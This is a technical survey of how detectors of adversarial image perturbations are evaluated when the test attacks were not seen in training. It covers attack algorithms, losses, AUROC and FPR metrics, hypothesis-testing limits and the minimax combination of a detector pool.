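# Evaluating adversarial example detectors when no detector matches the attack

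## Detectors, attacks and the two evaluation settings

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. One defence leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, a second model that estimates the probability that each input is adversarial. Many detectors work well against the attacks their designers had in mind, but in use they also receive inputs from attacks they weren't trained on.

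In *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024) distinguish two settings for evaluating a pool of ready-made detectors that a defender can combine. In one setting, the pool includes at least one detector trained for each attack in the test, while in the other, some attacks have no such detector. A reported score is hard to interpret without knowing which setting it came from.

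### The classifier and the attacker's problem

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a probability for each class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents an image as a vector $x$ of numbers between 0 and 1. The network first computes one unbounded score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The prediction is the class with the highest probability. Some detectors take only the logits as input, which is ten numbers for a classifier with ten classes.

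Tiny changes to an image's pixels can greatly change a classifier's scores. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why with a linear model. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ to each input with a positive weight and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each input with a negative weight. The score then rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$ the score rises by about 9, although no input changes by more than 3% of its range. In the paper's demonstration on GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, a change of 0.007 per input, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label.

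The attacker's problem, in its usual form, is

$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p < \varepsilon} \ell(x, x'; \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the natural image, $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters, and $\ell$ is a loss that the attacker wants to make large. The constraint keeps the altered image $x'$ inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) point out that this is a relaxation of the older and harder problem of finding the smallest change that flips the label. The relaxed problem always has a solution, but that solution may not fool the classifier. Their framework, *MEAD*, which tests detectors against several attacks on each image at once, counts only the images that fool the classifier.

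An attack strategy is a specific way to solve this problem, defined by the norm, the perturbation size $\varepsilon$, the algorithm and the loss.

### Norms, sizes and algorithms

The norm is the ruler for the change. $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_1$ adds up the absolute changes, $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input. Values of $\varepsilon$ in different norms are not comparable. The largest sizes that Granese, Picot and colleagues use are 40 in $L_1$, 2 in $L_2$ and 0.5 in $L_\infty$. Spread evenly over 3,072 inputs, an $L_1$ budget of 40 allows a change of about 0.013 each and an $L_2$ budget of 2 allows about 0.036. The $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets every input move by half its range, which is hard to call slight. (An attacker need not spread the budget evenly, of course.)

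The algorithm is the search procedure. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of detectors, divides attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. The first five algorithms below are white-box and the last three are black-box, following the division in MEAD.

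- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient: $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats that step at a smaller size and clips the result each time, so that it stays within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016).
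- PGD, projected gradient descent, works like BIM but starts from a random point inside the ball. The standard reference is Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.
- CW, from Carlini and Wagner, minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty, which keeps falling until the wrong class leads by a chosen margin.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the classifier as linear near the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats. It has no fixed $\varepsilon$.
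- Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, uses the classifier's scores but no gradients. It tries square-shaped changes at random positions and looks for ones that raise the loss.
- HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, gets by with the predicted label alone. It estimates the gradient direction from the labels of points near the decision boundary.
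- The spatial transformation attack rotates and shifts the image, following Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. No norm bounds it, so the tester limits the angle and the shift instead.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would find significantly better maxima. If they are right, PGD can stand in for a whole family of attacks when the goal is a robust classifier. The result is much less reassuring for the designer of a detector, because the maxima themselves lay far apart, at roughly the distance expected between random points in the ball. Attacks that do equal damage to the classifier can therefore end at quite different images. The conjecture also assumes a fixed loss, which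 an attacker can change.

### Four losses and where they push an image

Most attacks maximise the adversarial cross-entropy (ACE), which is large when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. Granese, Picot and colleagues added three more objectives: the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the Fisher–Rao distance (FR) and the Gini impurity score. Here $p$ is the classifier's probabilities on the natural image, $q$ is its probabilities on the altered one, and $y$ is the true label. The table gives each formula and its values for two altered versions of a two-class image. The natural image has $p = (0.9, 0.1)$, and the first class is correct. The classifier mislabels one altered version with confidence and the other only narrowly.

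| Loss | Formula | Confident flip, $q = (0.1, 0.9)$ | Narrow flip, $q = (0.49, 0.51)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | $-\log q_y$ | 2.30 | 0.71 |
| KL | $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i / q_i)$ | 1.76 | 0.38 |
| FR | $2 \arccos \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$ | 1.85 | 0.95 |
| Gini | $1 - \sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}$ | 0.09 | 0.29 |

An attacker who maximises ACE, KL or FR prefers the confident flip. KL and FR ignore the true label and measure how far the prediction has moved, but here that leads to the same place. Gini depends on $q$ alone and peaks when all classes are equally likely, so its attacker prefers the narrow flip. The confident flip has exactly the same Gini value as the untouched image. (The square root in MEAD's formula is absent from the textbook Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_i q_i^2$. It changes the values but not the location of the maximum.)

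A small experiment in MEAD shows the same thing geometrically. Granese, Picot and colleagues drew 300 points from each of two overlapping clouds in the plane, trained a simple classifier to separate them, and attacked it with PGD. The ACE attack moved points across the decision boundary into the other class's region, while the Gini attack moved them towards the zone where the classifier was most uncertain. The Gini attack also needed a much larger perturbation to reduce the classifier's accuracy to 50%, with an $\varepsilon$ of 5 compared with 1.2 for ACE.

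### Detectors and how to score them

A supervised detector learns from both natural and adversarial examples, so its developer has to choose an attack before training. An unsupervised detector learns from natural examples only. Feature squeezing, for example, compares the classifier's prediction on an image with its predictions on simplified copies, which have fewer colours or some smoothing, and treats disagreement as suspicious. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) instead groups detectors by what they depend on, which may be a particular attack, a particular classifier structure or a labelled training set. Whether an attack is matched or unmatched depends on the detector's training data, so an unsupervised detector has no matched attack.

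Every type of detector flags an input when the probability it assigns to the input being adversarial exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Two measures are common in this literature, and neither requires choosing $\gamma$ in advance.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random natural one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, a detector might score 20 adversarial images, giving 18 of them 0.9, one 0.3 and one 0.1. It might also score ten natural images, giving three of them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.35 and the other seven 0.2. These images form 200 pairs of one adversarial and one natural image. The adversarial image scores higher in all 180 pairs that include an image at 0.9, in seven of the ten that include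 the image at 0.3, and in none that include the image at 0.1, so AUROC is 187/200, or 93.5%.

The false positive rate (FPR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR) is the share of natural inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the adversarial ones. In the same example, 95% means 19 images out of 20, so the threshold must be low enough to catch the one that scores 0.3. Three of the ten natural images score above that, so the FPR is 30%.

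Now suppose the adversarial image that scored 0.3 scores 0.15 instead. AUROC drops only to 90%, but the threshold must be lowered to catch that image. Every natural image now scores above the threshold, so FPR at 95% TPR jumps to 100%. AUROC averages over all pairs of adversarial and natural images, whereas FPR at 95% TPR depends on the few adversarial images that are hardest to detect. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and be useless to anyone who needs to catch nearly every adversarial image. Some recent work adds the reverse measure for people who need to avoid false alarms. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026), for example, also reports the share of adversarial inputs caught when only 1% of natural ones raise an alarm.

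### The matched and unmatched settings

Granese and colleagues define their settings using two sets. The set $\mathcal{K}$ contains the attack strategies that the defender's side knows about, and $\mathcal{Q}$ contains one detector for each of those strategies. The attacker knows everything about the classifier but nothing about the detectors, and can use several strategies on the same image. Adaptive attacks, which also exploit knowledge of the detector, fall outside both settings. The defender has no data and cannot retrain anything, so it can only combine the detectors' outputs.

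In the matched setting, which Granese and colleagues call optimal, every attack in the test belongs to $\mathcal{K}$, so the pool has at least one detector trained for it. In the unmatched setting, the test includes at least one new strategy $k^* \notin \mathcal{K}$, and no detector in the pool was trained on the examples it produces. They consider this setting more realistic, and they test it with MEAD's collection of attacks and its rule that a detection counts only if the detector catches every successful attack on an image.

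How closely an attack must resemble the training attack to count as matched is a matter of convention. The matched experiments test a pool of the ACE and KL detectors against attacks that use the ACE and KL losses, with the same algorithm and norm as in training. The perturbation size often differs. On one of the two datasets, the stated training size is 0.125, while the test sizes range from 0.03125 to 0.5. If perturbation size counts as part of the attack strategy, only the tests at 0.125 are fully matched.

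Other researchers make much the same distinction under different names. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a "standard" setting, with a separate detector for each attack family, and a "cross-attack" setting, in which a detector trained on PGD is tested on four other families. Ben Hmida and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which a single detector is trained on a mixture of attacks and tested on each of them. They do not call that detector attack-agnostic, because it was trained on every attack in the test. In this report's terms, all of those attacks are matched.

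### The datasets, the classifier and the detectors

Granese and colleagues run their experiments on CIFAR10 and SVHN, two standard collections of small colour images. CIFAR10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and SVHN has digits cropped from street photographs of house numbers. The classifier under attack is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, with a test accuracy of 93.3% on CIFAR10 and 95.5% on SVHN.

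The pool holds four deliberately simple networks, called the shallow detectors, which take only the classifier's logits as input. Each is named after the loss used to generate its training attacks: ACE, KL, FR or Gini. The pool is compared with NSS, a single supervised detector based on natural scene statistics, which are regularities of ordinary photographs that adversarial changes tend to disturb. Granese and colleagues chose NSS because it had the best overall record in MEAD, where its average AUROC on CIFAR10 was 71.8%, against 66.4% for feature squeezing in second place.

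| | Shallow detectors | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The classifier's ten logits | Statistics of the image itself |
| Model | Three fully connected layers of 256 nodes | Support vector machine |
| Training attack | PGD in $L_\infty$, one loss per detector | PGD in $L_\infty$ |
| Training $\varepsilon$, CIFAR10 | 0.125 | 0.03125 |
| Training $\varepsilon$, SVHN | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The combined pool therefore differs from NSS in its input, type of model and training size, and in using four detectors instead of one. If either performs better, the method of combining detectors is only one possible reason.

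### Three meanings of "optimal"

The word "optimal" causes trouble in this literature because it has three meanings that are easy to run together.

In the "optimal setting", the pool contains, for each attack, a detector trained on that attack. "Optimal" refers to this match, not to how good the detector is. Granese and colleagues call a detector "effective" only if it separates clean from corrupted inputs with high accuracy for at least one of the attacker's strategies. Training a detector on an attack makes it likely to be effective but does not guarantee it.

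In statistics, the optimal, or most powerful, test has the highest detection rate possible at a given false positive rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this test flags an input when the ratio of its probability under the attack to its probability among natural images is high enough. Nobody knows those two probabilities for real images. A shallow detector is also unlikely to come close to the optimal test, because it uses only ten logits and discards the other information in the 3,072 pixel values.

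The "optimal detector" in the title of the 2024 paper is the minimax mixture, a weighted combination that minimises the worst-case divergence from any detector in the pool. It is optimal only relative to that pool. If every detector gives an adversarial image a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 of being adversarial, any weighted average of them also falls in that range, so at a threshold of 0.5 the mixture does not flag the image.

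## Why no single detector is best against every attack

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best possible detector for one known attack and shows why that detector is usually not the best for another.

Let $p_0$ be the probability density of natural inputs and $p_k$ the density of the inputs that attack $k$ produces. The most powerful test against attack $k$ at a false positive rate of $\alpha$ flags $x$ whenever the likelihood ratio $r_k(x) = p_k(x)/p_0(x)$ exceeds a threshold $c$, chosen to give exactly that rate.

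*Lecture 13* (Mackey, Zhang and Wang, 2015), a set of Stanford course notes, proves this by comparing the test with an arbitrary rival. Flagging a region of inputs adds the region's probability under $p_0$ to the false alarm rate and its probability under $p_k$ to the detection rate. So $r_k$ is the rate of detections per false alarm, and the best test flags the inputs where that rate is highest. Let $\varphi$ be 1 where the test flags and 0 elsewhere, and let $\varphi'$ be any rival whose false alarm rate is no higher. Then $(\varphi - \varphi')(p_k - c\,p_0) \ge 0$ at every input, because $\varphi$ is 1 wherever $p_k - c\,p_0$ is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Adding this up over all inputs shows that $\varphi$ catches at least as many attacked inputs as $\varphi'$.

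The converse of the lemma is that every most powerful test must have this form, leaving aside ties and perfectly detectable attacks. So a test that is best against both attacks A and B must flag the inputs with the highest $r_A$, and these must also be the inputs with the highest $r_B$. That can hold at every false positive rate only if the two ratios rank all inputs in the same order.

This applies to trained detectors too. Training a detector with the usual cross-entropy loss on equal numbers of natural inputs and inputs from attack $k$ pushes its output toward the probability $r_k/(1+r_k)$, which ranks inputs exactly as $r_k$ does. Even a detector that output this probability exactly would have learned the ratio only for attack $k$.

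### When one test is enough

Suppose natural inputs are single numbers from a standard normal distribution and the attack adds $s > 0$ to each. The likelihood ratio is $\exp(sx - s^2/2)$, which increases with $x$ for every $s > 0$. At a 5% false positive rate, the best test for every $s$ is therefore to flag inputs with $x > 1.645$. It catches 26% of attacked inputs when $s = 1$, 64% when $s = 2$ and 91% when $s = 3$. Statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful.

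This convenient case depends on the shape of the distribution. Mackey and colleagues give the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than the normal, as a counterexample. With a shift of 2, the ratio is 5.8 at $x = 2.4$ but only 1.6 at $x = 10$, because a value as extreme as 10 is nearly as likely without the shift as with it. With a shift of 10, the ratio is 0.1 at $x = 2.4$ and 101 at $x = 10$. The two tests therefore rank these two inputs in opposite orders, although the attacks differ only in size.

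In more than one dimension, no single test is best against every attack, even for normal distributions. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$, covariance $\Sigma$ and an attack that adds the vector $\Delta$, the best test thresholds $\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu_0)$. The lecture slides *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests* (2025) point out that the inputs this test flags depend on the direction of $\Delta$ but not on its length. For image attacks, changing only the perturbation size is roughly like changing the length of $\Delta$, although a larger budget can also lead the search to a different kind of image. Changing the loss, norm or algorithm is more like changing the direction.

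### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose natural inputs follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions. Attack A adds 2 to the first coordinate, attack B adds 2 to the second, and attack C subtracts 2 from the first. The table shows the share of each attack's inputs that each of four tests catches at a 5% false positive rate.

| Test | Flags an input if | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
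| Built for A | $x_1 > 1.645$ | 64% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Diagonal | $x_1 + x_2 > 2.33$ | 41% | 41% | 0.1% |
| Either coordinate | $x_1 > 1.95$ or $x_2 > 1.95$ | 53% | 53% | 2.5% |
| Chi-square | $x_1^2 + x_2^2 > 5.99$ | 42% | 42% | 42% |

The test built for A doesn't use the second coordinate, the only one B changes, so it flags B's inputs exactly as often as natural ones. Its AUROC against C is 8%, far worse than random flagging, because C moves inputs away from the region the test flags. An AUROC far below 50% can be a genuine result of this kind, even though it looks like a programming error. NSS, for example, scores 9.4% against the Square Attack.

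The diagonal test is the obvious compromise, but a fairly weak one. Another option is to flag an input when either coordinate is high, which amounts to running the two specialist tests side by side with stricter thresholds. This scores 11 points lower on A than the A specialist does, but 48 points higher on B. That is the basic case for keeping a pool of detectors, and the minimax mixture is one of several ways to combine them. But the pool of two is of no use against C, an attack that neither detector matches, because it flags fewer attacked inputs than natural ones.

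The chi-square test flags any input far from the centre. Like an unsupervised detector, it needs no information about the attack. It performs fairly well in two dimensions but much worse in higher ones. With the shift kept at length 2, it catches 21% of attacked inputs in 10 dimensions, the number of logits that the shallow detectors receive, and about 5.5% in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR10 image. This happens because each extra coordinate adds noise to the distance from the centre. A specialist measures only along the direction of the shift, so it still catches 64%.

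### The same effect with trained detectors

In MEAD's experiment with two clouds of 300 points, Granese and colleagues also trained support vector machines as detectors. Each was trained on natural points and points attacked through one loss or both. The table gives each detector's accuracy on natural and attacked points combined.

| Training attacks | Tested on ACE attacks | Tested on Gini attacks |
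|---|---|---|
| ACE | 71% | 62% |
| Gini | 63% | 87% |
| Both | 66.3% | 79.8% |

Each detector trained on a single attack is best on that attack. The detector trained on both falls in between, as the theory predicts, because training on a mixture of attacks teaches it to approximate an average of their likelihood ratios. That average is best for the mixture but generally not for any single attack in it. Here, the detector trained on both is 4.7 points worse than the specialist on ACE attacks and 7.2 points worse on Gini attacks.

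The test split held only 180 natural points, and some of those went into training the detectors, so a difference of three or four percentage points could easily be chance. The Gini detector's fall from 87% to 63% is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Differences between detectors on real images

In MEAD, feature squeezing and LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) have nearly opposite weaknesses, which is the clearest evidence on real images that no single detector is best against every attack. Feature squeezing is unsupervised, while LID is supervised and uses how an input's neighbours are arranged in the classifier's hidden layers. The table shows their average FPR at 95% TPR on CIFAR10, so lower is better.

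| Norm | Feature squeezing, KL attacks | Feature squeezing, Gini attacks | LID, KL attacks | LID, Gini attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 24.9% | 67.6% | 82.9% | 49.9% |
| $L_2$ | 36.9% | 67.2% | 70.7% | 61.3% |
| $L_\infty$ | 55.7% | 78.8% | 57.6% | 79.7% |

For $L_1$ attacks, feature squeezing is 58 points better than LID if the attacker uses the KL loss and about 18 points worse if the attacker uses Gini, so the ranking of the two detectors depends on which loss the test uses. At the largest perturbation size in each norm, feature squeezing's scores against KL and Gini attacks differ by at least 41.7 points (in $L_\infty$) and as much as 64.4 points (in $L_2$).

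Feature squeezing probably struggles with Gini attacks because it measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the image is simplified, and that change is smaller when the attack only narrowly flips the prediction. Suppose simplifying the image restores the natural prediction, (0.9, 0.1). The probabilities change by 1.6 in total if the attack had moved them to (0.1, 0.9), but by only 0.82 if it had moved them to (0.49, 0.51). Granese and colleagues give the more general reason that an unsupervised detector can easily mistake images near the decision boundary for natural ones.

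LID's weakness is less consistent. It detects KL attacks less well than Gini attacks in $L_1$ and $L_2$, but the reverse is true in $L_\infty$. A detector's weakness can therefore depend on the combination of loss and norm. NSS, the best detector on average, isn't the best against every attack. Against KL attacks in $L_1$, its average AUROC is 67.1%, compared with 92.9% for feature squeezing.

Two findings in MEAD qualify this. First, the choice of loss usually affects detection much less on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For example, NSS's average AUROC in $L_1$ stays between 97.0% and 97.4% for all four losses. Second, ACE attacks fool the classifier more often than the others, so an attacker who switches from ACE to Gini to avoid detection will fool the classifier less often.

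The shallow detectors miss some attacks more completely. In one test, Granese and colleagues attacked CIFAR10 images with PGD, using the FR loss and an $L_1$ budget of 40, and the Gini detector caught 0% of the adversarial examples. The logits still contained evidence of the attack. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports an AUROC of 98.8% on this attack for the four detectors combined, and the Gini detector is unlikely to account for that result.

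Against FGSM with the FR loss and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, the other three detectors do poorly, ACE worst of all, while the combination reaches 99.2%. The FR detector does poorly even though the attack uses the FR loss. It was trained on PGD attacks of size 0.125, so training with the same loss as an attack is not enough to ensure good detection.

Specialist detectors sometimes recognise each other's attacks. The 2024 paper includes a pool in which every detector recognises the attacks of all the others. ACE, KL and FR are the most likely members of such a pool, since all three losses favour confident misclassifications. The combined scores are consistent with this. For PGD in $L_\infty$ at a size of 0.03125, FPR at 95% TPR is 0.9% for each of the three losses and 21.5% for Gini. When likelihood ratios rank inputs in nearly the same order, one detector can cover several attacks, and adding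 the others to the pool adds little information.

### The "no free lunch" remark

The 2023 paper presents MEAD as empirical evidence for a "no-free-lunch-theorem" from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). As the 2023 paper paraphrases it, for each possible attack there is a defence that "provides no guarantees of robustness against any other attack".

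The original theorem is weaker than the paraphrase. Tramèr and colleagues write that, for any proposed attack, "it is possible to build a non-robust defense that ...". They call the theorem informal and put its name in quotation marks. "Non-robust" means that some attack beats the defence, whereas under the paraphrase, the defence has no guarantee against any other attack.

Neither version implies that a defence against one attack must fail against others, or that no defence can stop them all. The original hardly needs experiments to support it, because a lookup table of the images that an attack produced on the test set would detect all of them and miss almost everything else. Tramèr and colleagues use the remark to argue that success against existing attacks is only a sanity check. MEAD adds something more informative by measuring how unevenly detectors built in good faith perform across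 attacks.

Several proper theorems have similar names or themes, but most of them don't concern detectors:

- The original no-free-lunch framework, as *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) summarises it, proves that no optimiser dominates across all problems.
- *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) proves that, for a broad class of data distributions, any classifier with even modest accuracy is vulnerable to attack. A vulnerable classifier could still have a good detector in front of it.
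- *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that no deterministic classifier is more robust than all others against every attack, and that some mixture of classifiers always has a better worst-case guarantee than a given deterministic defence.
- *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) shows that a perfect defence against $L_\infty$ attacks would have zero probability of protecting against $L_2$ attacks, if adversarial examples were spread uniformly through a high-dimensional space. Real attacks aren't spread uniformly. NSS, trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks, still has an average AUROC of 68.7% on MEAD's $L_2$ attacks with the ACE loss, against 76.9% in $L_\infty$.

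Roussillon and Loiseau, in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, study detection, with spam and fraud as their main examples. Their defender doesn't know which type of attacker it faces, and each type chooses the input that serves it best. This game has equilibria only when both sides randomise. If the detector always gave the same answer to the same input, attackers would choose profitable inputs that pass. The basic model assumes the defender knows the possible types and how likely each is, so it doesn't cover an attack nobody foresaw.

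### How thinly a test can spread its power

A goodness-of-fit test is similar to a detector for unknown attacks, because it checks whether data follow a given distribution without specifying the alternative. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proves that any such test has appreciable power in only a limited number of directions. In every other direction, it detects small departures from the distribution hardly more often than it raises false alarms.

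The setting generalises the two-dimensional example above: normal noise plus a shift of length at most $K$, in any of a set of perpendicular directions. For each direction $i$, let $d_i$ be the largest difference between the test's detection rate and its false positive rate $\alpha$. Janssen shows that

$$\sum_i d_i^2 \le \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2}-1\right)$$

In the proof, the test is a function with values between 0 and 1 whose average on natural data is $\alpha$, so its variance there is at most $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. The gain in detection rate for a given shift equals the covariance between the test and that shift's likelihood ratio. Likelihood ratios for perpendicular shifts are independent, so each accounts for a separate part of the test's variance, and these parts can't add up to more than the total variance.

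With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $K = 2$, the right-hand side is about 2.55. A detection rate of 64% in one direction uses up 0.35 of that 2.55, so no test can reach 64% in more than seven perpendicular directions. A test that treats 3,072 directions equally can catch at most 7.9% of attacks in each. The chi-square test already catches 5.5%, so no other all-purpose test could do much better.

However, the bound loosens quickly for larger shifts. At $K = 3$ it already allows 64% in more than a thousand directions. It also assumes normal noise and treats all directions alike, whereas real attacks may use only a few. Janssen advises finding out which alternatives a test favours and choosing a test with the likely alternatives in mind.

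Inglot and Ledwina (1996) reach a more optimistic conclusion about tests that adapt to the data. In *Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman's Tests for Uniformity*, they show that such tests can match the efficiency of the Neyman–Pearson test for a large set of alternatives, in a particular asymptotic sense. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, replies that this kind of efficiency is only a form of consistency, and that no adaptive test is superior overall. A more basic difficulty for detectors is that Inglot and Ledwina's result requires many observations from the same source, while a detector that judges one image at a time has only one.

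### Attacks that no test can detect

The results so far concern a single test facing many attacks. Smirnov (2024) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* that some attacks defeat every test. In this setting, the natural data are $n$ independent standard normal numbers, and the adversary sees them before choosing how to change them.

In the simplest version, the adversary must move the whole data vector by a distance of exactly $R$. The adversary picks a random point at that distance that is as far from the origin as the original vector. The normal distribution looks the same in every direction, so the altered vector also follows the standard normal distribution, and there is nothing to detect. This works unless the original vector is shorter than $R/2$. With 3,072 coordinates, the length is nearly always close to 55, so the adversary can move the data by 100 without any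 test doing noticeably better than random flagging. Attack A in the two-dimensional example shifted inputs by only 2 but was caught 64% of the time, because it moved every input in the same direction.

Smirnov's main theorem covers an adversary who can add a fixed amount $a$ to each coordinate, subtract it, or leave the coordinate alone. For large samples, detectability has a sharp threshold. With $a = 2$, a defender can reliably detect an adversary who has to change more than about 63% of the coordinates, but can't detect one who can stop slightly short of that, even if the defender knows the adversary's strategy.

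Smirnov's adversary only has to change the data without being detected and, unlike a real attacker, doesn't have to fool a classifier. Natural images are also very different from independent normal numbers, and an attacker doesn't know their distribution well enough to reproduce it exactly. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that works against every conceivable alteration, but it leaves open whether an attack can fool a real classifier and be undetectable.

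## How a pool of detectors is combined, and what the guarantee assumes

Granese and colleagues derive their rule for combining the detectors' outputs from a minimax problem, which they solve separately for every input. For a given input, let $q_k$ be the probability detector $k$ assigns to that input being adversarial, and let $q$ be the combined score.

### From the objective to a mixture

The derivation starts from

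$$\min_{q}\ \max_{k}\ \big[-q_k \ln q-(1-q_k)\ln(1-q)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is a cross-entropy, the average log loss of the score $q$ if the input were adversarial with probability $q_k$. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome. If a detector gives 0.99, for example, the cross-entropy is 0.13 for a combined score of 0.9 and 0.69 for a combined score of 0.5. The maximum is taken over the detectors, so it is the largest cross-entropy that a given score has with any of them. The combined score is the number between 0 and 1 that makes this maximum as small as possible.

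Granese and colleagues call this objective computationally intractable and minimise an upper bound on it instead. Cross-entropy splits into two parts, $H(q_k) + D(q_k\|q)$. Here $H(q_k) = -q_k\ln q_k-(1-q_k)\ln(1-q_k)$ is the binary entropy of the detector's output, and

$$D(q_k\|q)=q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{q}+(1-q_k)\ln\frac{1-q_k}{1-q}$$

is the KL divergence, or the extra log loss from using $q$ when $q_k$ is the right probability. The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values, so

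$$\max_k \big[H(q_k)+D(q_k\|q)\big]\ \le\ \max_k H(q_k)+\max_k D(q_k\|q)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $q$, so we only need to choose $q$ to minimise the largest divergence from any detector.

The next step replaces the largest divergence with a weighted average, $\sum_k w_k D(q_k\|q)$, and maximises over the weights. The result is the same, because an average can't exceed its largest member and equals it when that member has all the weight. This is now a game in which the defender chooses the score and an opponent chooses the weights. Moving second, usually an advantage in such a game, gives none here because the average is linear in the weights and convex in the score, so von Neumann's minimax theorem lets the minimum and maximum be swapped.

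With the weights fixed, the best score is easy to find. Write $\bar q=\sum_k w_k q_k$ for the weighted average of the outputs. Then

$$\sum_k w_k D(q_k\|q)=\sum_k w_k D(q_k\|\bar q)+D(\bar q\|q)$$

The last term is zero when $q=\bar q$ and positive otherwise, so the best score is the weighted average $\bar q$. The amount left over, $\sum_k w_k D(q_k\|\bar q)$, is the mutual information between the choice of detector and its verdict. Suppose we draw a detector at random according to the weights, then flip a coin that lands on "adversarial" with probability $q_k$. The mutual information is how much we learn about which detector we drew from the result of the flip. It is zero if all the detectors give the same output, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$ if two detectors with equal weight give 0 and 1.

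The minimax mixture is therefore

$$q^\star=\sum_k w_k^\star q_k,\qquad w^\star=\arg\max_w\ \big[H(\bar q)-\textstyle\sum_k w_k H(q_k)\big]$$

where the expression in brackets is the mutual information written with entropies. The weights are the ones that make the pool look as divided as possible about this particular input.

Information theorists have long known this result in another form. If the choice of detector is the input to a communication channel and the verdict is its output, the maximum mutual information between them is the channel's capacity. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) attributes to Gallager and Ryabko the theorem that capacity equals minimax redundancy, the smallest achievable worst-case divergence. It also notes that the standard minimax theorem doesn't apply directly because divergences can be infinite. A pool of detectors avoids this problem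 as long as no detector outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the best score always lies within the range of the detectors' outputs, where every divergence is then finite.

### Finding the weights

Granese and colleagues find the weights with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, an iterative method for computing channel capacity. They start from equal weights of 0.25 for the four shallow detectors and leave the other settings at their defaults. Each round has two steps. The first computes, for each of the two verdicts $z$, the probability that detector $k$ produced it:

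$$\tilde w_k(z)=\frac{w_k\,q_k(z)}{\sum_j w_j\,q_j(z)}$$

where $q_k(1)=q_k$ and $q_k(0)=1-q_k$. The second step sets the new weight of detector $k$ in proportion to $\tilde w_k(0)^{q_k(0)}\,\tilde w_k(1)^{q_k(1)}$. Substituting the first formula into the second gives a simpler description: multiply each weight by $e^{D(q_k\|\bar q)}$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Detectors far from the current average gain weight, and detectors close to it lose weight.

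The table follows a pool with outputs of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.01, whose plain average is 0.1525.

| Output | Divergence from the average | Weight after one round | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.069 | 25.4% | 40.9% |
| 0.20 | 0.008 | 23.9% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.012 | 23.9% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.127 | 26.9% | 59.1% |

The first round lowers the score only from 0.1525 to 0.1504, while the optimum is 0.129. Near the optimum, each round reduces the two middle weights by only 8% or 9%. An implementation that stops after a few rounds will return something close to the plain average, so anyone reproducing the method should check that it has converged.

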